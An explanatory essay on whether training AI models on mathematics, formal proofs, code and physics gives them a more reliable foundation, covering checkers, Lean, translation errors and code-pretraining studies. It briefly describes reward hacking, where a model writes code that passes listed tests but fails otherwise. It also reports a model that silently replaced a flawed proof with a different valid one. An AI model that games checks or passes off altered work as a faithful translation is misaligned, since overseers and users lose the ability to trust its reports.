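# Do mathematics, logic and physics give AI systems a more reliable foundation than open-ended text?

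## What the claim says and how language models are trained

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, using patterns it learned from an enormous body of earlier writing. Most of that writing is ordinary text such as news, forum posts, encyclopaedias, novels and advertising. Much of it is wrong, and the errors are not labelled. Some researchers and companies think models would have a better foundation if they were trained much more heavily on mathematics, code, logic and physics, where a machine can often check an answer. They expect such models to reason better and make fewer mistakes in those subjects, and perhaps in others too.

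The idea is attractive because training depends on some signal of which outputs were good, and some subjects supply that signal easily and without dispute. A machine can reject a wrong proof, for example, but not a wrong opinion about whether a war was just, a question on which two well-informed people may never agree. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) similarly attributes the popularity of maths among model developers to its well-posed problems, whose answers are often a single number. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) describes a further hope, "math for AI", which draws on research suggesting that people who learn to solve mathematical problems get better at reasoning generally. That research supports the hope only by analogy, since people and language models learn in very different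 ways.

### Formal, checkable and open-ended tasks

Some mathematics is done in a *formal domain*, where the rules are explicit and a machine can decide whether each step obeys them. Proving in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even is a formal task. Lean is a *proof assistant*, software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules.

A task is *checkable*, or verifiable, if a program can mark the answer right or wrong without examining the reasoning behind it. "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" is checkable because a program can compare the reply with 24. The program would mark 24 right even if it came from a lucky guess or a derivation in which two mistakes cancel out.

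An *open-ended* task, such as answering "Should I tell my manager that I am looking for another job?", has no reference answer, and the quality of a response is a matter of judgement.

Most of what people call maths training can be checked but isn't formal. Zhou and colleagues describe a typical marking rule, in which a program penalises the model if its final answer isn't in a box and rewards it if the boxed answer matches the known one. Huan and colleagues likewise rewarded their model only for correct answers. Neither method required a person or a program to approve the intermediate steps. The idea of a machine that rejects every false step therefore fits work with proof assistants but poorly describes ordinary maths training.

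In *Rethinking verifiability*, Kim also distinguishes between two kinds of checkable task. Some coding problems come with test cases that anyone can run on a new solution, while a competition maths problem needs an answer key, which only someone who already has the answer can supply. A user who asks a model a new maths question has no key, so the check used to train the model is not available.

### The stages of training

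The first stage is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a very large body of text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that came next. If the model gave that token probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The penalty does not depend on whether the text is true, so training favours predicting a popular falsehood wherever the text repeats it. The result is a *base model*, which can continue a passage but has not been trained to answer requests. Developers sometimes continue pretraining on specialised text. The developers of DeepSeekMath-Base, one of the models that Zhou and colleagues examine, started with a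 coding model and continued its pretraining on a large mathematical corpus.

In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) the model learns to imitate written example answers. It still predicts the next token, but on a smaller and more carefully chosen collection of questions and replies. Other models often write the replies. Huan and colleagues, for instance, sampled solutions from a larger model, discarded those with a wrong final answer and trained a smaller model to reproduce the rest. The collections vary widely in size. Zhou and colleagues compare a model fine-tuned on about 10 million question-and-answer pairs from mathematics, science and engineering with LIMO, a model fine-tuned on 817 maths problems. The model learns to copy whatever the examples contain, including faulty steps in solutions that reach the right answer.

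In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers instead of learning from written examples, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. When a program decides the reward, researchers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). Given the question about 360, a model might write sixteen attempts. Each attempt that ends in 24 gets a reward of 1, the others get 0, and the update shifts the model towards the rewarded attempts. Because one model can give many different answers to the same question, researchers often report *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. Real products combine the training stages. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, an account of a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, describes pretraining on mathematics, code and other data, followed by reinforcement learning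 on chain-of-thought reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer.

The program that marks the answer is called the *checker*, or verifier. It may be an answer matcher, a suite of tests for computer code, a proof checker or a physical simulator. A checker tests only what its makers built it to test, so a model may be able to satisfy it and earn the reward without doing the intended task. This is called *reward hacking*. For example, a model might write a program that returns the expected outputs for the listed test cases but fails on all other inputs.

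For open-ended tasks, developers usually use a *reward model*. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer, and a second model learns from these comparisons to score any answer, including answers that no program can check. The score predicts human approval, so a persuasive mistake can score well. A newer alternative is the *rubric*, a list of criteria written for one question. A judge, usually another model, uses it to score the answer. A rubric for the question about the manager might include "mentions the risk of losing the current job early". Rubrics make the criteria more specific, but the score still depends on judgment.

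### Three readings of "a reliable foundation"

People who call mathematics a more reliable foundation may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

People who make this claim may mean that training on mathematics improves a model's reasoning in general, so that it also gets better at planning a journey, reading a contract or working through a diagnosis. This is a claim about *transfer*, a change in performance on one kind of task caused by training on another.

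Or they may mean **fewer errors in answers**. The model would then assert fewer falsehoods, and it would *abstain* (decline to answer, or say that a question cannot be answered) where it lacks the information. Better reasoning does not guarantee this, because a flawless calculation of someone's age from a misremembered date of birth gives a wrong age.

The most demanding reading of the claim is that AI systems gain **better judgement and conduct**, meaning that they make sound moral and social decisions, report honestly what they have done, and don't cheat when nobody is watching. The link with reasoning appears weakest here, because committing fraud also takes good reasoning.

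### The case for

Christian Szegedy of Google Research made an ambitious version of the claim in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020). *Autoformalisation* is the machine translation of ordinary mathematical or factual language into a formal language. Szegedy argues that it is a promising path to systems with sophisticated, general-purpose reasoning in all of mathematics and computer science. In a July 2019 draft, he went further and predicted that machines would surpass people in general reasoning within a decade, most probably through the development of a superhuman AI mathematician.

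Szegedy counts anything that can be specified precisely as mathematics, so checking a program, deriving the consequences of a physical model and proving a theorem are all the same activity. A system that could learn to reason in any area of mathematics could therefore probably handle any science that had been formalised precisely. Translating informal mathematics into formal language matters because people have formalised so little. The proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took more than 20 person-years to formalise. A system could invent theorems instead, but nobody knows how to define which theorems are interesting, and the result might be mathematics that people could not read. Szegedy therefore wants the system to learn from human mathematical writing. He expects reasoning and translation to improve each other, because better reasoning fills larger gaps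 in informal arguments and better translation supplies more formal material to learn from.

Slides by the Topos Institute (2026) call the progress made in this direction in 2025 "amazing", though they add that people still checked and corrected the translations. It is less clear how to judge Szegedy's larger forecast. Silicon Reckoner's *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?* asks which humans he had in mind when he made a related prediction of a "human level" mathematical reasoning engine.

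Harmonic, a company that builds theorem-proving models, bases its commercial mission on a similar argument. Its founding statement says that "the language of reasoning is mathematics" and that today's models are often as confident about wrong answers as about right ones. Harmonic promises that formal reasoning will give output "guaranteed to be correct". It also expects such models to be "fundamentally safe" in ways that current ones are not, and to lead to more reliable systems in other domains. The statement therefore includes all three readings of the claim, but the evidence it gives concerns theorem proving. Harmonic's system, Aristotle, solved 83% of problems on a version of MiniF2F, a benchmark that includes olympiad problems, when it could pass simple subproblems to trusted algebra software, and 63% when the full proof had to be in Lean. Harmonic's *Announcing Our Series C Funding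 As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence* reports formally verified solutions to five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. These are real achievements in mathematics, by the company's own account, but Harmonic supports its promises about safety and other domains only with argument.

The appeal to physics comes mostly from Elon Musk. Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted xAI to build a general AI whose purpose is "to understand the universe". In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from November 2023, he said that the tools of physics apply to any arena in life. He described them as critical thinking, which includes reasoning from first principles and considering the extremes. He was talking about how to approach a problem and made no claim there about training data. xAI comes closer to such a claim in its account of Grok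 4, where it reports expanding its verifiable training data from mainly maths and coding to "many more domains". In Metacast's *Elon Musk's Gives AI Updates!!!*, a machine-made transcript of what appears to be the Grok 4 launch, an unnamed speaker claims that rewards for verifiable outcomes can train a model to think from first principles and correct its own mistakes.

Musk has also proposed applying that reasoning to facts. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*, he wanted Grok to rewrite human knowledge, adding what was missing and deleting errors, and then to retrain the model on the result. Reasoning can expose a contradiction between two sources, but deciding which is right usually requires evidence that neither contains.

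The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five favourable conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than only passed or failed. When these hold, a developer can make many informative updates to the model. Andrej Karpathy similarly argues in *Verifiability* that a system can practise a task if it can start afresh, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each.

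Wei supports his law with the observation that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he notes, a benchmark that is hard to verify would struggle to become popular. There are therefore few benchmarks that could count against the law by showing AI solving tasks that are hard to verify.

Easy checks also help after training. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, argues that an unreliable AI solution is acceptable if verifying it is far easier than producing it. Yang (2026), in *LLM's Verification Problem*, gives code, calculations, formal proofs and web links as examples, since a user can run code or click a link. Clicking a link shows only that the page exists, so the user still has to read the page to see whether it supports the claim.

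### The case against

A formal system contains no test of whether its premises are true. A proof assistant given the premises that all mammals live on land and that whales are mammals will accept a proof that whales live on land. Szegedy's own argument includes this limit, since he calls mathematical reasoning general only where it starts from "fully formalized premises". The limit matters little in pure mathematics, where mathematicians choose their axioms, but in medicine or history most of the difficulty lies in finding out what is true. A proponent can fairly reply that formalisation at least makes the premises explicit, so people can inspect them, and removes bad inference as a source of error. Those benefits are worth having, but they fall well short of guaranteeing that the conclusion is true of the world.

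Someone also has to translate the question into formal language. Szegedy says this is hard even for mathematical papers, where assumptions appear in distant passages and the same notation has subtly different meanings. He warns that a system might train on its own mistranslations and get steadily worse, or learn to formalise one field well but never extend to another. Programming has a milder form of the same problem. Keles points out that a machine checks only the facts a person chose to state, and doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system. A proof can therefore be valid, or a test can pass, and still answer a slightly different question from the one the user had in mind.

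The broadest objection is that most questions people ask have no checker. Huan and colleagues observe that most uses, such as dialogue and following instructions, call for language skills and common sense that maths alone does not test. Wei gives two examples that count against his own side. Checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Everyday purchases can be just as hard to check. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most household goods have flaws that their owners never notice because they do not know what to look for. One commenter on the post says that when a shopper wants the best fridge by his or her own long-term values, the difficulty starts before any checking, because nobody has defined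 the problem well enough to check an answer.

Proponents can answer that more tasks are becoming checkable. Wei shows how work done in advance, such as writing an answer key or a good set of tests, makes a task easier to check, and xAI's "many more domains" suggests that companies are doing this work at scale. But Wei also says that for some tasks this preparation helps without making the check trivial. A good measurement may also be of the wrong thing. Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include maths, code and the time people spend watching videos. A company can measure viewing time exactly and train a system to increase it, but the viewers may be no better off.

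The argument from speed of learning also supports the wider claim less than it first seems to. If models improve fastest where checking is easy, their abilities should be very uneven, as Wei and Karpathy both expect. Wei predicts a "jagged edge" of intelligence, with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks. Karpathy says that models lag behind on creative and strategic tasks, and on those that mix real-world knowledge with common sense. For tasks without a checker, he writes, improvement has to come from the "neural net magic of generalization" ("fingers crossed", he adds) or from weaker means such as imitation.

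## What a checker establishes and what it leaves open

Answer matchers, test suites for code and proof assistants all return a pass or a fail, but a pass establishes something different in each case. This matters for training because the model gets the same reward for a pass regardless of how much it establishes.

### Answer matching

An answer matcher compares the model's final answer with a stored answer, called the key. It extracts the final answer from the model's reply, usually from a box or the last line, and converts both answers to a standard form so that "0.5" and "1/2" count as equal. A pass establishes that the extracted answer equals the key under the matcher's rules.

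A bad method can receive the full reward. A model that simplifies 16/64 by striking out both 6s gets 1/4, which is correct. The same method turns 16/62 into 1/2, nearly twice the true value.

Matchers can also reject correct answers. One that compares text too literally rejects "x > 2 and x < 5" when the answer key is "2 < x < 5", and training then pushes the model away from a correct answer. Sometimes the key is wrong. If a question asks for every number whose square is 9 and the key contains only 3, the matcher rejects the correct answer, "3 and −3".

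Experts make such mistakes too. The research institute Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. In June 2026 the institute published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. An error in a problem or its answer key can cause a right answer to be marked wrong, so scores on the old version need careful interpretation.

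### Unit tests for code

A test suite runs the model's program on a set of inputs and compares each result with the expected output. A pass establishes that the program gave the expected output on those inputs, but not that it would do so on others.

A model asked for a function that identifies leap years might write one that returns "yes" for every year divisible by 4. This function would pass tests for 2023, 2024 and 2000 but be wrong about 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Adding 1900 to the tests would catch this mistake, but the next program may have a different one. Gaps in the tests also make reward hacking possible.

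Tests can be too strict as well as too weak. For example, a test might require a function name that is missing from the task description. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task benchmark in which models must fix real problems in open-source software. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, so this figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of the 500.

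### Proof assistants

Lean takes a formal statement and a proof of it. People and models usually write the proof with short commands called tactics, such as one that simplifies both sides of an equation, and Lean expands these into a complete derivation. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows Lean's rules and that the derivation ends in the original statement. A faulty tactic can't make a false statement pass, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces.

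A pass establishes that the statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in the file. This is far stronger than a pass from a test suite, because a proof about every whole number covers even those nobody would have thought to test.

An accepted proof can establish less than this. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step in unfinished work, and also lets an author add new axioms. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) therefore describes success in formalising a proof as getting Lean to accept it with no "sorry" and no extra axioms. Even then, the theorem's assumptions may contradict each other. For example, Lean will accept a proof that every number that is both even and odd equals 7. The theorem is useless, but the proof is valid because no such number exists.

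The kernel also has no record of who proved what first, so it cannot establish whether a result is new. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, each with a formal proof that a machine can recheck. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI attributes the arguments to its model and takes responsibility for their correctness. Scientific American reports that the key step in one result from OpenAI's Astra model combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019, which the company's first press release did not seem to acknowledge. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

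### AlphaProof and later provers

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the most complete example of a model learning from a proof checker. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, published in Nature.

Such a system needs a huge supply of formal problems, and people have written relatively few. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that DeepMind fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about 1 million problems, from middle-school exercises to olympiad questions, into Lean statements. The training set contained 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia (2025), or about 80 for each original problem. AlphaProof then practised on them by reinforcement learning, without needing model solutions written by people. It attempted proofs, Lean checked them, and training strengthened the choices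 that led to accepted proofs.

Mistranslation does little harm at this stage. If the translator turns "positive integer" into "integer", the problem is no longer the one in the textbook, but it is still precise, and Lean can still check a proof of it. The system gets useful practice as long as the new problem is neither trivial nor impossible. But a correct proof of the wrong statement is no use to someone who wants an answer to the original question.

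For especially hard problems, DeepMind added test-time reinforcement learning, in which the system trains on the target problem and variants of it instead of the 80 million general problems. A variant might be a special case that is easier to prove. The system can learn from its proofs of the variants even while it still cannot solve the target problem.

Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, matching the score of a silver medallist. The systems took several days, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), whereas human contestants get nine hours. Nature Asia reports that the researchers acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problem.

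*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* credits AlphaProof's formal output with "completely eliminating" hallucinations and specious reasoning. This claim is fair for the steps of a proof, because Lean's kernel rejects invalid steps, but too strong for answering a question as a whole, which also includes translating the question into Lean.

Formal provers have improved quickly since then. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, a demanding contest for university students, and that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. Harmonic's Aristotle and AxiomProver have also produced formal solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Some of the larger projects still relied on people. Two experts worked with Numina-Lean-Agent to formalise the Brascamp–Lieb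 theorem, and a mathematician spent ten days guiding the formalisation of a result in mathematical physics.

Lean also has a public leaderboard for hard formalisation problems. Axiom Prover ranked first, with 264 solved. The organisers had hoped that publicly available models would be unable to solve most of the problems at launch. They prefer problems with a known informal solution, so a high score mainly shows skill at turning known mathematics into formal proofs. The organisers review each problem before adding it, and software verifies the solutions automatically. This division is sensible because only a person who understands the problem can judge whether the formal version states it correctly.

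### When the formal statement means something else

A formal statement can look identical to an ordinary mathematical one but mean something different. For example, a − b + b = a is always true in ordinary arithmetic, but it can be false in Lean when a and b are natural numbers (the whole numbers from 0 upwards). Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 because there is no natural number −2, so 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5 instead of 3.

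Lean accepts all four of the following statements:

```lean
import Mathlib

example : (3 - 5 + 5 : ℕ) = 5 := by norm_num

example (a b : ℕ) (h : b ≤ a) : a - b + b = a :=
  Nat.sub_add_cancel h

example (a b : ℤ) : a - b + b = a := by ring

example : (10 : ℚ) / 0 = 0 := by simp
```

The first statement is the surprising one. The second restores the school rule by assuming that b is no larger than a, and the third does so by using integers (ℤ), which include negative numbers. A translator has to notice that one of these repairs is necessary, although the original sentence may not show this.

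The last statement is about division by zero. In ordinary mathematics 10/0 has no value, but in Lean a function has to return something for every input, and the designers of its mathematical library, Mathlib, chose 0. The claim that a car that covers 10 kilometres in 0 hours has an average speed of 0 kilometres per hour is meaningless, but a careless translation turns it into 10/0 = 0, which Lean accepts. This convention does not make Lean inconsistent, because rules that would fail when y is zero, such as x/y × y = x, carry the condition that y is not zero. It can only mislead readers who assume that the division symbol means what it does in a textbook.

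Bastounis and colleagues construct a subtler example. In it, a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but it presupposes that n exists. If the equation is x + y = n, then x = n and y = 0 always solve it, so no such n exists and r is undefined. A natural Lean translation uses a function that returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 when the set is empty. Lean therefore computes n = 0 and r = 1 and accepts the theorem without any sign that the textbook's n does not exist.

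They then prove that no algorithm can decide, for every equation in a suitable infinite list, whether the number exists. They conclude that perfectly faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. This is a worst-case result about an infinite family of cases, for which people have no general method either. It does not show that a translator must often fail on an ordinary textbook. A cautious translator could also add the existence of n to the theorem as an explicit assumption. The theorem would then differ slightly from what the textbook asserted, but a reader could see what remained unproved.

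### Translating proofs and whole books

Lean may also accept a proof that uses a different argument from the written proof it is supposed to translate. Bastounis and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1, along with a wrong proof. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. The researchers asked the model to translate this argument into a Lean proof that compiles. The model found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. A user who saw only that the Lean proof compiled might conclude that the original argument was sound.

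The usual procedure encourages this. The model revises its Lean proof until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement, not against the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, a faithful translation of it can never pass, so the model can succeed only by finding another proof.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. The model took about 88 hours to find its solution and another 17 to formalise and check it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Bastounis and colleagues found that the written paper and the accompanying Lean code differ. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The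 closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, so it is weaker. The Lean code also proves a different bound on the fluid's pressure, by a different argument.

These mismatches don't show that the theorem is false. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatches matter mostly to people who read the paper to learn from it. A mathematician who uses the m + 4 estimate in her own work relies on a step that the cited Lean theorem does not establish.

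AI can help find such mismatches as well as create them. GPT-6 Astra identified the difference between m + 4 and m + 5 in under four minutes, but the researchers had already told it which lemma worried them. They describe checking both proofs by hand as delicate and very time-consuming.

Translating a whole book is harder, because every definition has to be right as well as every theorem. In spring 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Lean users who looked at the files criticised them harshly. Meta reported that it had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0%. Brian Nugent examined the algebraic geometry folder, for which Meta's website gave a figure of about 60%, and concluded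 that the project had proved every result already in Mathlib and none of the others.

These forum comments concern particular books and were quoted by critics of the method, so they do not give an error rate for all 26. But the gap between 56% and 0% on the same book is large, and it arose even though Meta had tried to check for faithfulness, mostly by using other AI systems. Expert readers found the problems quickly this time, but they may struggle as the files get longer. Bastounis and colleagues cite the AI company Anthropic's recent formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 13 million lines.

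### Checking ordinary language with logic

Developers can apply the same idea to claims outside mathematics. A model translates a set of rules and a claim into logic. A program called a solver then looks for a situation in which all the rules hold and the claim is false. If no such situation exists, the claim follows from the rules.

A solver can catch a plausible answer that skips a condition. Suppose a shop refunds any item returned within 30 days with a receipt, and a chatbot tells a customer that she will get a refund on shoes she bought 20 days ago. The solver finds a situation in which the policy holds but she gets no refund because she has lost the receipt. The chatbot's claim therefore does not follow from the policy, and it should ask about the receipt before promising anything.

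However, the solver checks only the translation, so a "valid" result doesn't show that the translation was right. Ordinary rules are full of gaps that a translator has to fill. "Within 30 days" might count from the purchase or from the delivery. Errors also add up over a long document. If a model translates each sentence correctly 95% of the time and a check relies on ten sentences, all ten will be right about 60% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. The verdict can be right more often than that, because some mistakes won't change it.

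### How small error rates grow

A checker that rarely makes a mistake can still pass many wrong answers if most of the answers it checks are wrong. Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidate answers, of which 50 are right. The checker passes all 50, along with 2% of the 950 wrong answers, which is 19. Of the 69 answers that pass, 19, or about 28%, are wrong. In training, each of those 19 receives the same reward as a correct answer.

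More generally, let r be the share of candidates that are right and f the share of wrong candidates that the checker passes. If the checker passes every right answer, the wrong share of accepted answers is

f(1 − r) / (r + f(1 − r)).

If f stays at 2%, about 2% of the accepted answers are wrong when half the candidates are right, but about 80% are wrong when only one candidate in 200 is right. The same checker is therefore quite dependable on easy problems but unreliable on very hard ones, where people most need help telling good answers from bad.

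Repeated attempts increase the chance that a checker will accept a wrong answer. If a model makes 100 independent attempts at a problem it cannot solve, and each wrong answer has a 2% chance of passing, there is an 87% chance that at least one passes. A user who sees only the accepted answer cannot tell how many others the checker rejected.

A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With two such checkers, only 0.04% of wrong answers would pass both, and under 1% of the accepted answers in the first example would be wrong. A second test suite provides no such protection against the leap-year mistake if both suites leave out the year 1900. The same problem can arise when one AI system reviews another's translations, because both may misread a sentence in the same way.

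For a proof assistant, f is close to zero once the formal statement is fixed, which is its great advantage over the other checkers. The translation into that statement has its own error rate, and the formula applies to that rate too.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Only some of OpenAI's recent mathematical results have been through a proof checker. In February 2026 the company published written attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics. After feedback from experts, it thought at least five were likely to be correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. The feedback also convinced OpenAI that one attempt it had been confident about was wrong.

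The next release was far larger. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results had Lean formalisations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledged that some unformalised results might contain faults.

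A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, Mint reports. A kernel catches this kind of error, provided that the formal proof follows the written one. The 17 affected manuscripts are about 2% of the release, but this is a poor guide to the true error rate because readers had barely started on the rest.

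Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the majority that have no Lean verification. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve as well, arguing that this is how open science works. The failures would also help readers judge the unformalised successes because, as with the 69 accepted answers above, the number of real successes depends partly on how often the model is right to begin with.

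Checking the remaining manuscripts will take a lot of human effort, and their quality varies. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the citations of other authors were better in the papers he looked at. A Lean proof would reassure both of them that a formal theorem is true, but it would not make a badly written paper easier to understand.

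Later in October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of particle physics, is mathematically well founded. This time the company withheld the 1,147-page proof. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof and wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it.

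## Code, mathematics and formal languages in pretraining

During ordinary pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of text its developers chose, with no checker to verify its output. Code or mathematics can therefore help only through the patterns it contains. For example, a program may define a variable on line 3 and use it on line 90. A model trained to predict such text might learn to keep track of distant details, which might later help it follow an argument in English. Researchers have tested this idea by mixing code into ordinary text and, in a stricter test, by first training a model on strings of meaningless symbols.

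### The early conjecture about code

According to Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen's *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024), Fu and Khot speculated in 2022 that training on code was at least partly responsible for making one series of OpenAI's GPT-3 models so much better than the series before it. They thought code had improved the models' step-by-step reasoning and their handling of links between distant parts of a text. Their guess was reasonable, but comparing two commercial models cannot show which change mattered, because the models can differ in many ways that their developer does not disclose.

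Developers have since used more code. It made up 4.5% of the pretraining data for Meta's Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3, according to *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025).

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023) attempted a direct comparison in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* They trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on about 100 gigabytes of text and 50 gigabytes of Python code, then compared it with two text-only models, one of the same size and one with 13 billion parameters. The model trained with code beat the text-only model of its own size on all six tests and the larger one on five.

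Outside programming, most of the margins over the same-sized model were small. The gain was 0.1 percentage points on science questions, 1.7 on Chinese law exams and 3.9 on analogies. On logic the score rose from 36.4% to 40.9%, but the difference may be a single question, since 8 and 9 right answers out of 22 would give those scores.

The comparison was also uneven. Petty and colleagues point out that the model with code was trained on about 42 billion tokens and the text-only model on about 26.5 billion, so the model with code may have done better because it had more training. The two models also divided text into tokens differently. Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned the smaller text-only model on instructions that included code. This helped with programming, but scores on science and analogies fell slightly.

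### Replacing text with code, or adding code to text

Petty and colleagues controlled the amount of data much more carefully. They trained models with 374 million parameters on English web pages and code from GitHub, where programmers share their work, and repeated each run from five random starting points. They used two designs because each leaves a different question unanswered.

In the replacement design, every model trains on 132 billion tokens, and code replaces text. This suits a developer who has a fixed number of training tokens and must choose between more code and more English. But when a score falls, the design can't separate the effect of adding code from the effect of removing English. A model with 50% code trains on only 66 billion tokens of English, so it may be worse at English simply because it trained on less of it.

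In the additive design, every model is trained on the same 132 billion tokens of English, plus a varying amount of code. If the share of code is m, the total is 132/(1 − m) billion tokens, or 264 billion at 50% code. Because the amount of English is fixed, a lower score can't be due to missing English. But adding code also lengthens training, which might itself raise scores, so the researchers also trained text-only models on the same total numbers of tokens.

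The table shows the change in scores, in percentage points, between no code and 50% code, calculated from the straight lines that Petty and colleagues fitted to their results.

| Task | Example | Code replaces text | Code added to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical notation, harder cases | Turn "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a formula | +7 | +8 |
| Five-digit arithmetic | Choose the product of 68,824 and 42,716 | +6 | +20 |
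| Active to passive | Turn "our vultures admired her walrus" into the passive | −21 | −13 |
| Shared word parts | Find what "pyre" and "antipyretic" have in common | −5 | −2 |
| General knowledge | Say how many legs a horse has | −4 | −5 |
| Reasoning about fantasy | Decide whether a devil controls a soul that got lost in the post | −2 | −3 |
| Implied meaning | Decide whether "sharks never attack anybody" means yes or no | −1 | 0 |

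Pretraining on code helped when the answer had to be written in a code-like notation. In this notation, a sentence about a hedgehog eating a cake becomes something like `eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = cake)`. The harder cases put a familiar phrase in an unfamiliar position. For example, "on the mat" might be attached only to the object of a sentence in the training data, but to the subject in the test. Text-only models trained for as long did not improve on these cases, so longer training does not explain the gain.

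Adding code made the models worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, a task that also requires recombining familiar parts but has answers in English. At 50% code, the fitted accuracy was about 64% for models with added code and 82% for text-only models trained for equally long. So the models with code had not learned a general skill of recombining parts that they could use in any kind of answer.

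The fall in general knowledge is more surprising, because models in the additive design were trained on just as much English as the model without code. Petty and colleagues suggest that the share of English matters as well as the amount. A small model may also have too few weights to store both code and English well.

They also looked at BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, leaving out those that test programming. In the analysis they report in most detail, more code widened the spread of effects and strengthened the gains on the tasks that benefited most, but the average effect was not statistically significant. Their discussion nevertheless says that code tends to improve overall performance at a significant level, which is a stronger claim than this test supports.

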